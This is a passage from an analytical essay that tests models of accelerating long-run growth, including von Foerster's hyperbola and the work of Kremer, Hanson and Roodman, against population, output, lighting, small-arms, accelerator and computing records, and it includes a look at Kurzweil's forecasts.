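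On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the end date. In 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people with 67 years left, so the next doubling takes about 33 years and ends in 1993. The following doublings take about 17, 8, 4 and 2 years, and infinitely many fit in before the end date.

The table compares the formula with the figures Kremer later used. The first two rows lie far outside the period that the engineers fitted.

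| Year | Von Foerster's formula (millions) | Kremer's series (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 16 | 4 |
| 5000 BCE | 28 | 5 |
| 1 CE | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,480 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,790 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,030 | 5,333 |

The formula matches Kremer's population estimates closely from 1500 onwards but poorly before that. It gives four times his figure for the start of farming and little more than half his figure for the year 1.

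For more than thirty years after 1960, the world's population stayed above the formula's predictions. Umpleby published a follow-up article in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. But according to Roodman, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has halved since. The formula's growth rate in 1968 was only 1.7 percent, so population could stay ahead for decades after its growth began to slow.

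For November 2025, a year before the end date, the formula gives a population of 179 billion. United Nations projections put the population in November 2026 at about 8.3 billion.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had a formula and a loose argument about cooperation. Kremer, an economist, supplied a mechanism. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them. Kremer therefore makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people, g·N, where g is research productivity per person. Better technology supports more people in turn. Since N is proportional to A^(1/s), population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, and its growth rate is

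(dN/dt)/N = (g/s)·N

So dN/dt is proportional to N², which is the feedback equation with an exponent of 2, and N follows a hyperbola.

The exact hyperbola depends on the strong assumption that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. Kremer also works out a weaker case, in which each invention adds a fixed amount. With s at one third, the growth rate of population then varies with N^(2/3) instead of N. Population still grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date, but along a different curve. When Kremer estimates the exponent from the data, he gets values between 0.9 and 1.4, which he advises readers to treat skeptically.

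Kremer's population series runs from one million BCE to 1990. He relied on a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 BCE, on the 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for dates from then until 1920, and mainly on United Nations figures after that. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, and leaving out everything before 200 BCE hardly changed the result. Kremer argues that random errors in the early figures would tend to hide the relationship, because underestimating the population at one date makes a small population seem to grow fast in the next period.

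Most of the fit comes from the large difference between ancient and modern times. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BCE, when it rose from 50 to 100 million. Between 600 and 800 CE there were about 200 million people, so the growth rate should have roughly tripled, but it was 0.05 percent. Kremer's tests for a structural break (a date at which the relationship changes) gave mixed results. He found little sign of one when he gave more weight to long periods, in which fluctuations average out. Without that weighting, or with the latest decades left out, he could find breaks in 200 BCE, in 1800 and around 1970.

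Kremer's full model also accounts for the slowdown that ended von Foerster's curve. People adjust family size gradually, so once technology improves fast enough, output grows faster than population and income per person rises. If richer people have fewer children, population growth then falls because of prosperity rather than famine.

### Five regions that lost contact

Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on world totals, comparing regions whose inhabitants had no contact with one another. According to Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, rising seas separated the Old World from the Americas and Australia at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. In Kremer's model, the time a region needs to multiply its population by a given factor is inversely proportional to its starting population, so a region with a tenth of the people needs ten times as long. If the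 regions began with similar techniques and population densities, the largest should have been furthest ahead by the time Columbus restored contact.

Levels of technology in 1500 did follow the order of land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania, which lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone tools, came fourth. Flinders Island, with 680 square kilometres, lost its last inhabitants about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off, according to Kremer, quoted by Collins in *More people, more ideas*.

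If the order had been random, the chance of all five regions matching the predicted ranking would have been 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate those influences from the effect of population. The Tasmanian case also faces the objection to Henrich's model that people may have dropped tools they no longer needed. The comparison is reasonable evidence that larger connected populations produce and keep more techniques. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because an exponent of one half would have produced the same ranking as an exponent of 1.

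### Hunting, farming and industry as separate modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each with its own doubling time, and doubts that a single accelerating process is needed to explain it. He started from estimates of world output that DeLong had built from population figures. For the period before farming, he replaced Deevey's population figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetics, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million by around 750,000 BCE.

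Hanson fitted the series in two ways. In the first, he added four exponentials, so growth seems to accelerate as the faster ones come to dominate the total. In the second, he combined three exponentials with the formula economists use for substitutes and complements.

| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Dominant from | Doubling time in the combination | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
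| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode matches no obvious kind of economy. Hanson thinks it appears only because a plain sum cannot shift from farming to industry gradually enough. His combination formula includes a constant that sets how sharp each transition is. The fitted value makes the shift from hunting to farming fairly abrupt because it treats the two as close substitutes, which is plausible since they compete for land. It treats industry as a complement to farming, since machines made in one part of the economy raise output in the other. That transition is so gradual that the industrial part overtakes the older part only in 2020, more than two centuries after the first steam-powered factories.

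Hanson's two models, the sum and the combination, had average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison favors Hanson's models because they have eight adjustable constants each, while a hyperbola has two or three, and more constants almost always give a closer fit.

Hanson therefore used only data up to 1900 to forecast the growth of world output over the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The combination formula, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it placed the transition to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that these models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

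One can also test Hanson's account outside the output series. If a new mode grows at its own constant rate from the start, it should exist as a small, fast-growing activity long before it affects the total. Hanson found a possible example in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He rightly treats the match with the 15-year doubling time of his industrial mode as weak evidence, because other measures of science doubled every 10 or 20 years and one could pick whichever fitted.

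The transition to farming is harder to check because, as Hanson admits in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, the data on foragers and early farmers are poor. His model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, without the revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists have placed around 50,000 years ago. He thinks recent finds favour the smooth version. According to the final version of Hanson's paper, each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. This pattern is weak evidence for a law because there are so few modes to compare.

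### One hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve twenty years later and treated it with more statistical care. He studied gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and left out earlier dates, partly because the figures are so conjectural and partly because language may have changed how ideas spread. His basic equation is

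growth rate = c·Y^B

where Y is gross world product and c is a constant. This is the feedback equation again, with B equal to p − 1, so growth is exponential at B = 0 and follows the hyperbola of von Foerster and Kremer at B = 1. Roodman's estimate for B is about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 32 percent of the remaining time instead of half.

Roodman added random shocks to this equation to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A society that loses a third of its people starts the next century from a lower level and so grows more slowly for a while. Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as a separate error, whereas Roodman's model carries each shock forward into later growth. He ran the model 10,000 times, starting from 10,000 BCE. In a smaller set of 20 runs, one economy took off by 3000 BCE, and others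 had not done so by 5000 CE. The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Infinite output is practically certain in Roodman's fitted model, although he had hoped that randomness would make it only a possibility. The range reflects randomness in history and uncertainty in the estimates, but not the chance that the equation is wrong.

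He tested for that by fitting the model to the data up to one date and checking where the next figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the growth that came before them. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among his 14 tests would be about 1 in 100. After 1990, four figures in a row were lower than the model predicted. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than a smooth acceleration would predict, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

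A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent and end date grows by 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and doubles in about nine years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on DeLong's figures, gives a longer list of doubling times, which also shorten and then lengthen. The first doubling after year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still.

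Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he thinks the tendency to accelerate has a basis in ordinary economics. In his example, one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much output to reinvest, the next generation can add four units to each input, bringing each to 6. Output then rises to 36, a ninefold increase after the previous generation's fourfold one. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that such a system is unstable in either direction.

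Several writers have used this history to argue about AI. In his 2019 post *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the end of the hyperbola to the slowdown in births, which meant that wealth no longer produced more researchers, and suggests that AI could restore the link. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that human fertility may not limit growth where machines can replace labour. Tom Davidson (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) developed the economic case that AI able to do people's work could make growth accelerate again.

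### How much of the early record is guesswork

All these fits depend on numbers that often have hardly any direct evidence behind them. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six long-run population datasets and describes the method behind all six as educated guesswork. DeLong introduces his own figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". McEvedy and Jones, whom Roodman quotes, had Roman and Chinese censuses for some periods but wrote "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" about the others.

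Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether such data can support the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. He found almost no evidence for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets that he believed no economist had analysed, and found that the better ones were slight evidence against the claim. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition at that time explains the evidence at least as well as the claim does. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in premodern growth.

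The acceleration within the farming era depends on an uncertain estimate of how many people were alive in the year 1. Kremer cites average growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. His series puts the population in the year 1 at 170 million. If it were about 280 million instead, the two rates would be equal and there would be no acceleration. The demographer John Durand put the figure at around 300 million.

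Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft, accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. Throwing them out removes one point in favour of a continuous curve, but it also removes one of the main points against it, because growth in that period was slower than the curve implies. He objected more strongly to the alternative. Three exponentials with abrupt jumps between them need more constants, and they fit the data since 1500 badly, although these are the best data available. People take the jumps seriously, in his view, only because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden changes, and that is no more reliable than the population guesses. (Hanson's combination formula escapes the objection about fit, since it allows gradual transitions, but it pays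 for them with extra constants.)

Roodman, in his reply to Garfinkel, complained that the essay tests too narrow a claim. He argued that the growth rate need not be exactly proportional to size, because any exponent B above 0 implies acceleration towards infinity at a finite date, and his own estimate of B was 0.55. Yet he found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and that these may all lie in the past, though he thought a simple theory that would produce them was lacking.

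The broad acceleration holds up despite errors in the tables. If population had always grown by 0.073 percent a year, counting back from 170 million people in the year 1 would give a population of two around 25,000 BCE. Doubling the starting figure moves that date by less than a thousand years. Since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, average growth must have been far slower for most of that time. But this arithmetic is consistent with either a single rise in the growth rate when people took up farming or a hyperbola. Garfinkel thinks growth before industry was probably irregular, under a rough upper limit, rather than hyperbolic or cleanly exponential. That seems the most natural reading of figures that jump around so much.

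### English productivity since 1250

England has much better records than the world as a whole, including wages and population over six centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues used them to estimate productivity, the output that people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital. When land is fixed and technique does not change, more workers mean lower wages. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − α × population

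where α measures how strongly extra workers depress wages. The Black Death of 1348 killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so the change between the 1340s and the 1360s reveals α, which comes to 0.70. Once α is known, productivity is whatever part of wages population cannot explain.

After 1300 the population shrank and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back where they had been in 1300. This suggests that technique had improved little in those three centuries, since better technique would have left people better off at the same population. In the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, departing from the old pattern in which one rose as the other fell.

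In their full model, productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. The estimated start date has been more stable than the rates. A 2023 draft also put it at 1600 but estimated growth at 3 and then 6 percent per decade. The simplest version of the model gives 4 and 19 percent. The full model's rates are lower because it attributes part of the industrial boom to new capital and to steam power, which made production less dependent on land. Output can therefore accelerate much more than technology does, so using gross world product to measure technology can mislead.

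Bouscasse and colleagues built the breaks into their model, so these figures do not prove that growth jumped suddenly. They let average growth change in 1810 and at one other date between 1550 and 1800, and they estimated that other date. In the simple version of the model, the most likely decade for the earlier break is 1600, and the probability that it came before 1640 is 59 percent. They did not fit a smoothly accelerating curve for comparison.

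A rough comparison is possible, though. Multiplying the population growth in von Foerster's formula by 0.70 gives the productivity growth it implies.

| Period | England, full model, per decade | Von Foerster's formula, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 2.2% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 5% | 3.6% |

The later figures are surprisingly close. The first row fits poorly, since growth of 1.2 percent per decade adds up to a gain of about 50 percent by 1600, and England shows none. The hyperbola is still not quite ruled out. In the simple version of the model, the 95 percent range for average growth before 1600 runs from −1 to 2 percent per decade, because a run of bad luck could have cancelled a positive trend. That range also includes the 0.4 percent per decade that Kremer's world population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. England is also one small country, and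 it may have stagnated while techniques improved elsewhere. The English record is therefore evidence against a smooth curve that applies everywhere, but it is compatible with a noisy curve for the world as a whole.

### Telling one curve from several

A hyperbola and a chain of exponentials differ most clearly in the middle of an era. Von Foerster's curve implies that the growth rate rose continuously between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, by a factor of about 13. Hanson's account implies that growth stayed near 0.08 percent a year from the time farming dominated until industry began to matter. Measuring growth within the farming era to within a few hundredths of a percentage point would be enough to decide between them.

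| Period | Kremer's series, per year | Von Foerster's curve | Hanson's farming mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 to 1000 BCE | 0.058% | 0.021% | 0.081% |
| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.122% | 0.040% | 0.081% |
| 1 to 1000 CE | 0.044% | 0.067% | 0.081% |
| 1000 to 1500 CE | 0.094% | 0.132% | 0.081% |

The steady rate is nearer to the data in three of the four rows. But raising only the population estimate for the year 1, from 170 to 300 million, changes growth in the preceding millennium to 0.18 percent a year and turns growth in the following millennium into a slight decline. A twofold error at one end of a thousand-year period shifts the estimated annual growth rate by 0.07 percentage points, about as much as the rate itself. Errors of that size are quite possible before 1500, so the table cannot settle the matter.

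The data since 1500 are much better, but they cover only one acceleration and the slowdown after it. Over that period, a gradual change from one exponential to another can look just like part of a hyperbola. To tell the two apart, researchers would need population estimates for several regions over thousands of years, based on evidence that does not depend on a historian's assumptions about how growth should have gone. Some archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each century as an indicator of population. Garfinkel gives this evidence some weight, but Christiano does not trust it for this purpose, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, and the most interesting dates are those when such changes happened.

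The coming decades will test Roodman's version more clearly. If world output is still growing by a few percent a year in 2063, when his 95 percent range ends, his fitted hyperbola will have failed, as von Foerster's did. A new burst of growth before then would be harder to interpret, because Hanson's model also allows for one.

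## Long records of light, firearms, particle energy and computing

Part of Kurzweil's thesis is that performance at a single task keeps growing exponentially as people replace one method with another. Testing this requires measuring performance in the same way across several methods, which population and output data don't do. Records of this kind exist for light, infantry weapons, particle accelerators and computing, and the one for light goes back to open fires.

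### Light

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared the efficiency of light sources from prehistory to the 1990s in lumens per watt, the visible light a source gives for the power it consumes. He ran his own experiments for the oldest sources. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the flickering with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil.

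Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports that an open fire gave 0.00235 lumens per watt and a compact fluorescent bulb 68.3, a gain of about 29,000-fold, or 15 doublings. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's growth rates for each stage, and the doubling times can be calculated from these.

| Stage | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire to Palaeolithic oil lamp | 0.0004% | 170,000 years |
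| Palaeolithic lamp to Babylonian lamp | 0.01% | 6,900 years |
| Babylonian lamp to candles of the early nineteenth century | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| 1800 to 1992 | 3.5% | 20 years |

The growth rate rose 25-fold after the earliest stage, then fourfold, and then almost 90-fold around 1800. Ten of the 15 doublings came in the last 192 years.

The early rates are rough. At 0.04 percent a year, efficiency would have quadrupled between the Babylonian lamps and 1800. But Nordhaus estimates a gain of perhaps tenfold from open fire to the first lamps and 900-fold after 1800. That leaves only about threefold for the period between. The length of the earliest stage is also uncertain. A tenfold gain at 0.0004 percent a year takes nearly 600,000 years, and if people had lit fires for twice as long before they made lamps, the rate would be half as high.

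The labour cost of light began to fall faster at the same time. Big Think quotes figures from the writer Matt Ridley for how much light an hour's work at the average wage could buy. An hour's work bought 24 lumen-hours from a sesame-oil lamp in 1750 BCE and 186 from a tallow candle in 1800. It bought 4,400 from a kerosene lamp by 1880 and 531,000 from an incandescent bulb by 1950. This amount grew by about 0.06 percent a year before 1800, 4 percent from then until 1880, and almost 7 percent from 1880 until 1950. Part of the later growth came from higher wages rather than better lamps.

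If a hyperbolic curve ended in 2029, like Korotayev's, and matched the nearly eightfold gain before 1800, it would only slightly more than double from 1800 to 1950. The actual gain was about 2,900-fold. Measuring growth over shorter intervals can also make recent growth look faster, as it does with stone tools, but the square-root rule would explain only about a fourfold rise in the growth rate around 1800.

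Our World in Data's *Light at Night* uses a separate series for Britain and estimates that lighting efficiency has increased 1,000-fold since 1700, close to Nordhaus's figure. In a radio programme on WFDD, Nordhaus called the improvements between Babylonian times and 1800 "very modest" and the change of pace afterwards enormous. The presenters linked this acceleration to the growing number of scientists doing methodical experiments.

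White LEDs have since overtaken all earlier lamps in lumens per watt, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Our Best Lamps Still Can’t Equal the Luminosity of the Sun*. But no lamp can exceed 683 lumens per watt, which the definition of the lumen sets as the value for pure green light at the wavelength the eye sees best. White light can only give less. The fluorescent bulb had already reached a tenth of that limit. If efficiency kept growing at 3.5 percent a year, it would reach the limit before 2060.

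So light had at least two growth regimes. Growth before 1800 was very slow and may have sped up gradually, but four dated sources are too few to tell. After 1800 it was fast, and successive paradigms (gas, kerosene, electric filaments, fluorescent tubes) sustained it for two centuries. New paradigms can't keep lumens per watt growing for much longer, although light could still get cheaper.

### Eight centuries of small arms

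Weapons are harder to measure than lamps, because no single property captures how good they are. The energy of an arrow or bullet as it leaves the weapon, for instance, followed no regular trend. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, therefore combined four properties of more than 120 infantry weapons, mostly Western European and American, from longbows to assault rifles. They call the combination a figure of regularity:

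F = k·V^a·D^b·M^c·R^d

V is the speed of the projectile in metres per second, D the effective range in metres, M the mass of the projectile in kilograms and R the number of shots per minute. The researchers, from a US Army laboratory, set the exponent a at 2, as in the formula for kinetic energy. They then looked for the other exponents that best fit the weapons' scores to a given growth curve.

They tried five curves: a plain exponential, Kurzweil's double exponential, exponentials with a quadratic or cubic exponent, and two exponentials joined in 1832. With a quadratic or cubic exponent, the logarithm of the score rises with the square or cube of the time since a starting date. According to a 1979 article by John Lienhard, technology in general sped up in 1832. Gunsmiths adopted the percussion cap and the Minié ball at about that time.

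| Curve | R² | BIC | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponent | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic exponent | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Two exponentials, joined in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

BIC measures how well a curve fits the data, with a penalty for extra constants, and lower values are better. To measure forecast error, Kott and colleagues fitted each curve to the weapons known in 1800 or 1900 and tested it against later ones.

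The researchers prefer the quadratic exponent, which they consider the best overall in simplicity, fit and forecasts. The two exponentials fit better by both R² and BIC but forecast poorly. The forecasting test is hardly fair, since nobody can estimate a growth rate for the years after 1832 from weapons made before 1800. The researchers reject the plain exponential partly because it gives the rate of fire an exponent of only 0.02, although armies worked hard to make guns fire faster.

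The five values of R² aren't directly comparable, because each curve has its own exponents and so is fitted to a different measure of a weapon. The researchers chose each measure because it made its curve fit, which builds in some regularity. The small differences in the table therefore can't show which curve the weapons followed.

The preferred formula does at least give a fixed yardstick:

F = 1.1 × 10^−6 · V^2 · D^2.35 · M^0.61 · R^0.39

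Kott and colleagues list the properties of eight weapons as examples, and the scores below come from putting those properties into the formula.

| Weapon | Year | Score | Growth per year since the weapon above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 29 | |
| Crossbow | 1250 | 16 | None (a fall) |
| Handgonne, an early gun | 1350 | 5 | None (a fall) |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 70 | 2.5% |
| Wheel lock musket | 1595 | 680 | 1.6% |
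| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 1,100 | 0.4% |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 21,000 | 2.0% |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1,100,000 | 2.9% |

The early gun scores about a sixth as much as the longbow, which fits Kurzweil's account that a new method starts out worse than the one it will replace. Growth then slows from 2.5 to 0.4 percent a year as the musket matures, and speeds up again with the rifle. Eight examples are too few to represent the whole dataset, but they look more like a chain of S-curves than like the quadratic curve, on which growth rises steadily from 1.1 percent a year in 1500 to 2.3 percent in 1800 and 3 percent in 2000.

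Most of the gain since the Brown Bess comes from range, which rose from 75 to 550 metres and has the largest exponent. An army that cared more about weight or cost would score the same weapons differently.

The quadratic curve also can't be extended far into the past. It reaches its lowest point in 1200 and rises again before that, which would give soldiers in the year 400 weapons as good as those of 2000. At the recent end, the best weapon in the data only reaches the level the curve passed in 1991. Kott and colleagues expect a score about six times as high by 2050. They calculate that computerised aiming, heavier bullets and slightly higher speeds could supply nearly all of it, though they don't predict that these projects will succeed.

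Small arms improved faster after about 1830 than before, so one constant rate fits poorly. These data are not enough to tell whether improvement sped up steadily or changed from one rate to another around that time.

### Particle accelerators

Physicists use accelerators to smash particles together, and the energy a machine reaches limits what they can discover. On a semi-log plot, the record energies form the Livingston curve, one of the cleanest examples of a chain of S-curves. *Big and Small*, by the radio astronomer Ron Ekers (2009), describes how each type of accelerator from 1930 onwards improved exponentially up to a ceiling, and physicists then introduced another type. The record energy rose by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years, doubling every 1.8 years on average.

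Money as well as ingenuity kept the curve going. Ekers takes up an argument by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who thought that a field that reaches its limit of growth falls into disorder, dies out or reorganises. Reorganising mostly meant finding a richer sponsor. Research moved from individuals to institutes, then to national laboratories and finally to international ones, which have no larger sponsor to turn to. Each move lifted a limit on resources.

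The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, began collisions at 7 trillion electronvolts in 2010 and reached 13.6 trillion in 2022. Livingston charts usually show the beam energy a machine would need to reach the same collision energy by firing at a stationary target. That beam energy grows with the square of the collision energy, so it rose almost fourfold between 2010 and 2022. At the old doubling time, it would have grown more than 400-fold by 2026. CERN's next big upgrade will produce more collisions at about the same energy.

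The slowdown began before the Large Hadron Collider. The previous record holder, the Tevatron near Chicago, reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts in the late 1980s. From then until 2022, the equivalent beam energy doubled only about every six years, less than a third as fast as before. Accelerator energy had grown at roughly one rate for six decades, so a semi-log plot made in 1990 would have shown a nearly straight line, but growth has been much slower since.

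Ekers gives a similar envelope for the sensitivity of radio telescopes, which rose 100,000-fold after 1940 as astronomers switched from huge single dishes to arrays of smaller ones. (He puts the doubling time at three years, but that gain over nearly seventy years implies about four.)

### Computing before and after the Second World War

Kurzweil's strongest example is computing. In 2001 he plotted the speed of 49 famous calculators and computers, in instructions per second for each $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators, like those used in the 1890 US census; relay machines, like the one Alan Turing's colleagues used against German ciphers; vacuum tubes; transistors; and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted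 his double exponential to this series.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices and starts from arithmetic by hand. Its unit of computing power is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For later machines, Nordhaus linked a series of more demanding tests. As a check, a colleague had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. This direct test showed that the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the linked index gave 410 billion, so linking the tests had added little error.

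Nordhaus then estimated how fast the price of computing power fell in each decade. The table uses his continuous rates.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945 to 1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
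| 1995 to 2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The figure for the years before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nordhaus's most likely date for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. After the break, the doubling time lengthened for three decades, for reasons Nordhaus could not find, and then fell by more than two thirds, so growth did not accelerate steadily.

The two accounts differ most for the first half of the century. Kurzweil's three-year doubling implies a gain of about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus's rates imply about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus's early data are weak, and he considers them reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 devices from before 1940. But estimates of the devices' performance vary by at most a factor of three, which is far too little to explain the gap. Kurzweil chose famous machines, which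 may have been the best of their day, and Nordhaus counts operating costs, which stayed high as long as a clerk had to press the keys.

Other evidence supports slow progress before the war. In 1909 the Burroughs company claimed that a clerk with its adding machine worked six times as fast as one with a pencil. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events, averaging 75 seconds for additions that took the American 120. The abacus is more than two thousand years old, and a skilled user was about four and a half times as fast with it as with written arithmetic, so an expert could calculate almost as quickly in the Middle Ages as in 1900. Technology could also be lost. Ekers notes that the technology of the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 80 BCE that used bronze gears to predict eclipses,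 disappeared for a millennium.

The timing of the paradigms doesn't match the changes in growth rate very well either. Mechanical and electromechanical machines together brought perhaps a tenfold gain, while the decade of fastest growth, 1985 to 1995, fell entirely within the era of integrated circuits. Nordhaus stresses that the growth of the last three decades in his data came from improving one design, descended from a computer architecture of 1946 and an Intel chip of 1971. That chip, the first microprocessor, preceded the decade of slowest growth since the war.

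Kurzweil's claim does hold for part of the record, though the growth had not been under way since 1890. Computing per dollar kept doubling at least every two years between 1945 and 1975, even as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

### Dividing performance by price

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) argued that the double exponential comes from the choice of measure. Kurzweil finds one only when he divides performance by price, as in calculations per second for $1,000. Modis sees two S-curves behind it, one for rising performance and one for falling cost, and says their ratio need not be a double exponential. He would fit the two curves separately before dividing one by the other.

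A simple example supports his point. Suppose that performance grows at a constant rate a, while the price falls slowly at first and then faster, until it falls at a steady rate r. The growth rate of performance per dollar then rises from a to a + r and levels off. While it is rising, it can easily look as if it will keep rising, and a forecaster who assumed so would badly overestimate later growth.

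But division by price can't explain the break in the 1940s, because the break also appears in Nordhaus's figures for raw speed. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person. The typical machine of the 1940s was 1,670 times as fast, and that of the 1950s 118,000 times. Growth in raw speed also slowed sharply in the late twentieth century and then picked up again, which fits neither a double exponential nor a single S-curve.

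The rate of decline also depends on whether one measures the price of computers or of computing power. The US government's price index for personal computers fell by about 29 percent a year from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus estimates that the price of computing power fell by 58 percent a year from 1990 to 2002. One reason for the gap is that a computer now does much more than compute. In late 2005 the processor in an $809 Dell computer cost $218, and most of the rest paid for drives, ports, software and assembly, whose prices presumably fell more slowly.

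### The forecast for 2023

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. That rate was his estimate for one human brain, which he got by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He wrote that his figures for 2000 onwards assumed the kind of calculation performed in neural network connections, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. But the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines reaches 2 × 10^16 in late 2023 without assuming any such saving.

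Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on which operations one counts. Graphics cards for personal computers are a good test, because they are cheap for their speed and suit neural networks. The table uses the launch prices and advertised speeds of three of Nvidia's fastest cards. The 32-bit operations use numbers with about seven significant digits. The low-precision operations use numbers with far fewer digits, and their advertised speeds assume that the chip can skip half of the calculations.

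| Card | On sale from | Launch price | 32-bit operations per second for $1,000 | Low-precision operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 16 trillion | Not compared |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 52 trillion | 830 trillion (8-bit) |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 52 trillion | 1,680 trillion (4-bit) |

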